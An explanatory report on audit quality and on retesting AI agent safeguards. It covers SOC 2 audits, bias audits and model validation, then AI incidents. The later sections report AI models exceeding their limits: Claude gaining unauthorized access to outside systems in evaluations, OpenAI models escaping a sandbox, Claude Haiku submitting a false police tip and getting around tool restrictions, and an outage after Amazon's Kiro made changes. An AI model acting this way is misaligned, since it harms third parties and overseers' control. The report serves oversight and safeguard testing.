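In February 2026, about six weeks before DeepDelver described the problem, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned about software vendors that promise SOC 2 compliance within weeks or even hours. Dozens of these vendors now compete, and most can't sign a report themselves, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to sign for them. One auditor said of certain firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them identical except for the client's logo.

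The critics quoted in the article work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and most sit on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group. They acknowledge that the software can save work by pulling evidence directly from a client's systems. Their complaint supports Delve's claim that templates are common in the industry as much as it supports DeepDelver's claim that copied reports are a problem.

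In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* described how a software vendor can compromise an auditor. The vendor might set the audit fee, impose a deadline, supply most of the auditor's clients or promise its customers a "100% pass rate". An accountant who gets 90% of her work from one vendor has a strong reason not to fail that vendor's customers. Under the guidance, auditors should limit such threats, and turn down or end the work if they can't.

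The AICPA then changed how accounting firms check each other. In a peer review, an accountant from outside the firm examines a sample of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When the risk seems high, reviewers may select about five audits led by different partners and compare them. Starting June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work and help them choose files.

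A copied report can look perfectly good by itself, so one report is not enough to reveal the copying. This is a problem for a buyer like Larkfield, whose engineer sees only her own vendor's report. DeepDelver could spot repeated results only because hundreds of reports had leaked.

A reviewer who samples five files should easily catch a firm that copies every report, but would often miss one that copies only some. The reviewer needs at least two copies in the sample to notice a match. If one audit in five is a copy, a random sample of five will contain that many only about 26% of the time. Reviewers can improve on this by choosing audits that finished suspiciously fast, and the alert lists whether timelines were reasonable as something to consider.

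The AICPA's position also bears on Delve's defense. The AICPA considers that an audit fails professional standards if the auditor does not design it around the client's risks, and so produces the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client. Using standard controls therefore does not justify standard testing. An audit firm whose work fails may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its finished audits. Larkfield would not learn from either step alone that the report in its files was worthless. No figures seem to have been published yet on how many SOC 2 audits have failed under the new scrutiny.

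### Honest audits that leave things out

An auditor can do careful work and still miss what the buyer cares about. DeepDelver describes a Delve client whose report came from a more reputable auditor and included tests that seemed specific to the company. But the report's description of the company's security mentioned measures, such as a particular way of protecting remote access, that were missing from the list of controls the auditor tested. A hurried reader would assume the auditor had confirmed everything in the document, although comparing the description with the list would reveal the gap in a few minutes.

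DeepDelver also alleges that the Type II reports from Delve's usual auditor listed all five SOC 2 criteria as covered, although the tests concerned only security. If so, the reports included no tests aimed at processing integrity, the criterion most relevant to an agent's mistakes.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results, and give applicants notice. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audit reports and notices at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

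The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers the tool they use. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets a company exclude a tool that affects who gets hired and may be biased. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that hid its audit from one that never needed an audit.

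This freedom may also make the published audits unrepresentative. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, a common legal threshold. The tools may be fair, or employers with lower ratios may have chosen not to publish. If 40 out of 100 employers had a ratio below 0.8 and only the other 60 published, no published audit would show a ratio below the threshold, even if every auditor measured correctly.

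Even complete publication would give employers only narrow assurance, because a bias audit doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Most managers presumably want to know that before they let it reject applicants.

### Meeting a standard but missing its purpose

Jin and colleagues mainly studied probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA from a crime scene points to a particular suspect. By March 2025, the makers of one leading product reported that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

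A forensic laboratory must run its own tests on the software before using it on real cases. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, and they resemble a test Larkfield could run of its agent on a copy of the live database. One goal is to find out where the software can be trusted. For example, if it works well on mixtures from two people but badly on mixtures from five, the laboratory should not use it on mixtures from five.

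ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues checked five public test reports against it. All five could count as compliant, yet all fell short of the standard's purpose, which was to lead laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever tests showed that it failed. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions.

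The standard's wording made this possible, because it leaves important terms undefined and calls for laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. The tests also concentrated on the software, although its results depend heavily on an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The reports left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

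Larkfield could easily write an equally weak rule. If a policy told staff to "consider the miss rate for high-impact actions", they could comply with one sentence in a meeting. They would find it much harder to comply without learning something if the policy required them to try at least 300 forbidden database changes and barred them from running the agent unattended if more than 5% got through.

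Five reports are a small sample, and they may not be typical of laboratories that keep their reports private. Jin and colleagues could judge only the testing that the laboratories wrote down. The study does not show that the software gave a wrong answer in any case. It does show that audit theater can occur even when organizations test a system themselves, as these laboratories did, instead of relying on outside certification.

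### Whether anyone approved a product because of a bad report

Showing that a report was bad does not prove that someone approved a product because of it. The report may have been one of many documents the buyer considered, or the buyer may have decided before it arrived.

DeepDelver gives a rare account from the seller's side. After getting its SOC 2 report, the company found that quite a few large customers never looked at it and "just tick some internal box and move on". Corporate Compliance Insights describes the same habit more generally, saying that once a vendor hands over the report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". The quality of the report made no difference to those buyers, who would have missed a failed control even if the report had disclosed it.

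DeepDelver also admits that the company closed deals using a public security page that DeepDelver says was false. The company later sent customers security questionnaire answers it knew were wrong, because Delve's software had based them on policies the company didn't follow. People rarely invent admissions that make their own employer look dishonest, though this one also helps shift the blame to Delve. This account is the closest thing here to direct evidence that false assurance won approval. But it comes from one anonymous seller, it doesn't say whether the product was an AI agent, and some of those customers might have signed anyway.

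| Case | What it shows about the audits | What it shows about approval |
|---|---|---|
| Delve | Leaked drafts suggest copied results; Delve denies fraud | One seller says false assurance helped close deals and some buyers read nothing |
| Accountants' warnings | Auditors report seeing copied reports | Little, beyond remarks that cheap reports can satisfy a contract |
| Local Law 144 | Few employers published audits, and nearly all of those had good results | Nothing about whether an audit led an employer to use a tool |
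| DNA software | Five reports met the standard but missed its aims | One court counted compliance in a product's favor |

The court in the last row had to decide whether a jury could see results from a DNA program. Jin and colleagues quote its conclusion that the program complied with the relevant standards and that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility". The court did give weight to compliance, but only as one factor, and nothing shows that it relied on any of the five reports in the study. A judge's decision to admit evidence also differs from a manager's decision to approve an agent.

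None of these cases shows a company approving an AI agent because of a bad audit. The Delve affair offers an unusual chance to look for one, because it cast doubt on many vendors' reports at once without changing the vendors' security. Large buyers could compare how they treated suppliers that had used Delve with how they treated similar suppliers that hadn't. If buyers had relied on the reports as evidence, they should have restricted or retested more of the Delve group's products in the following weeks. If they had only needed to have a report on file, they would have asked for a replacement and kept using the products. About 75 suppliers in each group would be enough to detect a difference between restricting 5% and restricting 20%.

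Some buyers did react. Delve acknowledged that its customers might be getting extra questions from their own customers and procurement teams, and offered them auditors' letters to pass on, as well as free re-audits and penetration tests. A letter would satisfy a buyer who wanted complete paperwork, whereas a penetration test could show whether someone can break in. Which of the two buyers asked for would suggest what they had wanted from the original report.

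Whether approvers read an audit report may also depend on who is liable for a mistake. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them. An approver who keeps a report mainly as protection against blame would then have a reason to read it.

### Audits that led to repairs

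The critics were looking for bad audits, so their cases can't show how common bad audits are. Some audits do find faults and get them fixed. For example, Apollo Research's attacks on Claude Code's action check led Anthropic to strengthen it.

Courts have also used laboratories' tests to exclude DNA results. Jin and colleagues describe two federal cases in which judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. In a third, the judge admitted some results and excluded others. The tests protected defendants because the laboratories had recorded where the software stopped being reliable. A report that sets no limits, like the five in the study, gives a judge much less basis for excluding results.

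Repairs like these have been the exception in AI. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, consultancies and law firms. Only some audits had the intended consequences, and product recalls, redesigns, new company policies and legal restrictions were fairly uncommon results. The studies predate most of today's agents, and many were by academics who had no power over the product, so they may be weak evidence about audits that a buyer demands before paying.

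Birhane and colleagues distinguish auditors who have a contract with the company they examine from those who don't. Hired auditors usually get better access but typically aim to limit the company's liability. Outsiders choose their own questions, but they struggle to get the information they need and may face retaliation. DeepDelver doesn't fit neatly into either group, having had the same access to the software as a customer while being free to publish criticism. Buyers can also combine access with independence by making access a condition of the sale and choosing the tester themselves.

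In the enhanced oversight program of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an expert re-examines work that a peer reviewer has already checked. The AICPA says the program has improved both accounting firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s. This is plausible, since reviewers who expect a second look are likely to be more careful, but the AICPA runs the program itself, and its announcement includes no figures.

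In DeepDelver's story, some prospective customers did not take the company's SOC 2 report at face value and asked to see the penetration test, which did not exist. To save those deals, the company began doing the security work already marked as complete in the report.

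## Whether safeguards are tested again after approval

A penetration test shows how well a product resisted attack on the days of the test. A year later, the vendor may have replaced the agent's model, and Larkfield's booking team may have connected the agent to new tools. Nobody seems to have published how many companies retest their agents' safeguards after such changes. The closest records come from hospitals, which have answered national surveys about testing their predictive models, and from banks, whose regulators describe what should happen once a model is in use. For agents, most of the public evidence comes from reports of failures.

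### Hospitals

Hospitals use models to predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis or miss an appointment. They often get these models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and a model that worked on other hospitals' patients may not work on theirs. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, the leading US supplier of such records, which performed much worse in an outside test than Epic had advertised. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model rated the patient with sepsis as riskier 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

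Paige Nong and colleagues published national figures on local testing in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which means checking whether a model works worse for some patient groups. Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test.

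Nong's 61% probably leaves out hospitals that tested only some of their models for accuracy, so the other 39% had not necessarily skipped testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports such hospitals separately. In 2023, 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% tested some. The table shows how the answers changed a year later, as shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI.

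| What the hospital did | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

These figures suggest that organizations do test systems again after accepting them. Only about 3% of hospitals appear to have reported no evaluation or monitoring after putting their models into use, and testing became more thorough within a year. But comparing the 71% with the 58% suggests that at least 13% of hospitals tested most of their models for accuracy without monitoring most of them in use.

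The hospitals that didn't know are harder to interpret because the person who answered was usually the chief information officer, and only 41% of hospitals made IT staff accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Another committee may have been doing the evaluations without that person's knowledge. At 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable, which could mean that several groups reviewed the AI carefully or that each expected another to do it.

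"Evaluated or monitored" is also a broad category. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's own data, so a vendor's marketing claims should not count. But a hospital could answer yes if it reran the model on last year's patients, or if someone glanced at a monthly chart. The survey did not ask for dates or results, or whether a hospital had ever switched off a model because of the results. It also covered only the models, and a hospital can know that its sepsis model is accurate without knowing whether the nurses, who are the safeguard, catch the model's mistakes.

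Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to test them than hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suggest that people may wrongly think administrative uses carry less risk. Larkfield's managers could easily make the same mistake, since a lost appointment looks like an office problem even when it could delay the start of a patient's chemotherapy.

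Newer figures cover how many hospitals use AI, but not whether they test it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year before. About a third had a chatbot for patients, and a similar share used AI to write discharge summaries. The testing figures are for an older kind of AI, which hospitals had had many years to learn to check.

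### Banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced the guidance on such models that they had followed since 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes good practice over a model's whole life:

- **Before first use**, the bank normally validates the model. This includes examining its assumptions and comparing its estimates with what really happened.
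- **While the model is in use**, the bank monitors whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If the results move outside limits that the bank has set, it considers adjusting or rebuilding the model.
- **When the bank wants a new use for the model**, it considers further analysis of that use and reviews whether the existing controls are enough.
- **When a vendor supplies the model**, the bank still validates and monitors it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

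The people who question a model should have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. If Larkfield followed this approach, moving its agent from laptops to live servers would count as a new use.

The guidance isn't binding, so regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing to cover. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for a model that estimates whether a customer will repay, but that guidance doesn't formally apply to an agent that can change the customer's account. The regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine controls for generative and agentic tools, and KPMG (2026) reports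 that the regulators plan to ask for information about these tools. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that bankers must meanwhile work out most of the problem for themselves.

The guidance is also better evidence of what experienced regulators think a careful company would do after approval than of what banks do. It sets no fixed interval for revalidating a model, and there seem to be no public figures on how often banks revalidate theirs.

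The approach relies partly on comparing a model's estimates with outcomes, which works poorly for an agent's safeguards. A bank can make the comparison because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid. When an action check lets a dangerous command through, often nobody learns that it was dangerous, so Larkfield could monitor its check for a year without finding out the miss rate. To measure that rate, someone has to try forbidden actions on purpose.

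### Incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed environment during an evaluation. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

An outside partner had built the environments for these evaluations. They were meant to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, as is normal in capability tests. Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

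A simple test from inside the environment could have revealed that it was online. Instead, the failure was found by searching old transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of such transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

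Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews a random tenth of its transcripts and only four transcripts in total contain a serious incident, it has a 34% chance of including any of the four, and its reviewers could still fail to recognize the incident.

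After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also added monitoring that can stop a run and gave METR wide access to investigate. It now expects evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model under test first look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision. Hospitals and banks normally check their models much less often.

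Most of this followed a public failure, which fits the prediction that people become careful again after something visibly goes wrong. But Anthropic had also done some rechecking before July. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the sets of tasks it trains its models on) for about a month, because it was making new ones faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty, and each had to be repaired and recertified before returning to training. This shows that a full recheck of things already in use can find many faults, though the 10% figure can't be applied to sandboxes or action checks, because the environments aren't safeguards. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms when the environments were flawed.

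Anthropic had also carried out a large security effort that spring, and acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that third parties ran. It rechecked the places where it expected trouble, but the problem came from a setting that someone else controlled, just as Larkfield depends on settings its vendor controls.

### The false police tip

The police tip was a less serious incident, but it took a long time to become public. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form falsely claiming that it might have information about a case.

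The main safeguard Anthropic has described for this test was a written instruction telling Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the problem and that the police did not know about it until the company told them on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called the delay "unacceptable". Public accounts don't make clear how much of that time passed before Anthropic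 noticed the tip. The breakdown matters because it determines whether the remedy is better monitoring, a reporting deadline, or both.

Repeating an ordinary test might not have prevented this. If someone had checked every month that Claude still obeyed its instructions, by tempting it to log in or buy something, Claude could have passed each time and still sent the tip, because nobody had thought to forbid it. Retesting can show that a safeguard still does what its designers intended. To find harms the designers never listed, people need a looser test, in which they let the agent work on a copy of the real system and then read everything it did.

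The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form when it should not have and getting around restrictions on software, data and tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

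Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The company already had the safeguard, but made restoring access depend on how well the monitoring worked. If Anthropic publishes the share of such actions that the monitoring catches, outsiders will be able to judge whether restoring access was justified.

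### An outage at Amazon

According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a tool that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to examine their costs went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The outage came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes.

AWS had two safeguards that might have prevented this. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and AWS normally requires a second person to approve a change. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need anyone else's approval in this case. Amazon blames the engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected, and calls the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

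Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have caused an outage without AI. But an agent may use an employee's access very differently than the employee would, so a company that gives an agent that access should check the limits on it again, even though nobody has changed them.

AWS responded by requiring peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to agents as well as people. Amazon called the outage "extremely limited" because it affected one service and led to no customer inquiries.

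A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported on a briefing note for a meeting about several outages. The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established". The note reportedly added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

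Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. Fortune also reported Amazon saying that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The public can't tell whether Amazon dropped a planned rule or whether the note described something narrower than the coverage suggested.

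On either account, the known responses involve adding reviewers or discussing them. This is a sensible start if the problem was that nobody else checked. But none of the reports describes a test of whether reviewers would notice a bad change, or a search for other engineers with broader permissions than expected. Amazon says it put "numerous safeguards" in place after the December outage, so it may have done both privately. Otherwise, it may have replaced a failed safeguard without measuring whether the new one works.

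In the one retail incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This could happen without any change to the model, tools or permissions, so a company that retested only when it changed the agent could have missed the problem.

### Why incidents are a poor measure of safeguards

Incident reports make safeguards look worse than they are, because nobody publishes a report when a sandbox works. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Most of those transcripts came from work in which Claude was never in a position to cause such an incident, so a rate of one in 120 million would understate how often the safeguard fails. Among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search, the rate was about one in 47,000. Both rates are low enough that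 the four incidents don't represent a typical run.

The incidents also came from unusual conditions. Evaluators remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and cybersecurity tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles. Anthropic's customers normally use models with those safeguards in place. For Larkfield, the incidents are better evidence of people misconfiguring environments than of how often a deployed agent will attack someone.

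Companies that look harder for failures will report more of them. Suppose one company has 10 serious failures in a year, reviews all its records and publishes all 10. Another has 40, reviews 5% of its records, finds two and publishes neither. A buyer who picked the company with fewer incident reports would pick the second, which had four times as many failures.

The same example shows why a lack of reported incidents isn't evidence of success. Anthropic had a serious incident in January but could not have reported it before August, because it didn't know about it. The Philadelphia police had a false tip in their records and didn't know that an AI had sent it. By Amazon's account, the December outage at AWS brought no customer inquiries, so the public might never have heard about it without a newspaper's reporting. Outages are also among the easiest failures to notice, whereas an agent could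 copy patient records to the wrong folder for years before anyone noticed.

Surveys also miss undetected failures, since the companies that told VentureBeat about agents passing tests and then failing could count only the failures they had noticed.

A fairer measure would start from a list of all approved agents, including those with no known problems. For each agent, researchers would record its safeguards, the date of the last relevant change, and the date and result of the last test. They would then calculate the share of safeguards tested since the last change. Hospitals already report similar information for predictive models, and researchers could survey software companies for the same information.

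### When to test again

The bank guidance and the incidents suggest that an old test result may no longer hold after any of four changes. The table shows what each change might mean for Larkfield. All the tests would use a copy of the live system with invented patients.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What Larkfield could test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The agent attempts the same kinds of action as before, and the check recognizes them | Repeat the forbidden commands from the last test |
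| A new tool | The safeguards cover everything the agent can use | Ask the agent to email an invented patient's record to an outside address |
| Wider permissions | A mistake would affect only a few records | Use the agent's new credentials to see which records it can delete |
| A new use | The old tests include the mistakes that matter most | Have the booking team write new test cases before the agent starts |

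A vendor's planned changes should also trigger a retest of the safeguards. Under the EU's rules, a change planned for in the original assessment may not require a new one, but a new model can weaken a safeguard even if its release was planned.

These tests can be small and still detect a large rise in the miss rate. Suppose Larkfield measured a miss rate of 10% before it approved the agent. After the vendor releases a new model, the engineer tries 20 different forbidden commands. If the check misses five or more, she investigates. If the miss rate is still 10%, she has about a 4% chance of a false alarm. If it has risen to 40%, she has a 95% chance of noticing. But if it has only doubled to 20%, she has a 37% chance of noticing. With 100 commands and an alarm at 16 or more misses, she would notice the doubling 87% of the time, again with about a 4% chance of a false alarm.

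(These figures assume that the commands are really different. A hundred ways of deleting the same table would tell her little more than one would.)

The timing of a retest can matter more than its size. In the earlier example, a check that misses 10% of dangerous actions cuts Larkfield's expected loss from $10,000 a month to $1,000. If an update stopped the check from working at all, the expected loss would rise by $9,000 a month. With a yearly test, the failure would last six months on average and cost an extra $54,000, while with a monthly test it would last about two weeks and cost an extra $4,500. A test after every update would catch the failure almost at once, if someone at Larkfield knew there had been an update.

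A company still needs some tests on a fixed schedule because not every change is announced, as Amazon's outdated wiki shows. Larkfield might run the 20 commands automatically every week and the larger set after any of the four changes, and have people spend a day each quarter looking for harms that neither set covers. If the weekly tests keep finding nothing and cost more than they could plausibly save, Larkfield could reasonably run them less often.

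Sometimes the change will arrive before anyone can run a test. Under the bank guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If Larkfield's vendor replaced the model on a Friday evening, Larkfield could go back to having a person approve each deployment until someone had run the commands on Monday. Anthropic did something similar when it turned off internet access until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

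Larkfield would also have to decide who runs the test. Its security engineer approved the agent, so a bad result would reflect badly on her. The company could give the job to a developer from another team. Before the first result comes in, it could also put in writing who has the power to suspend the agent.
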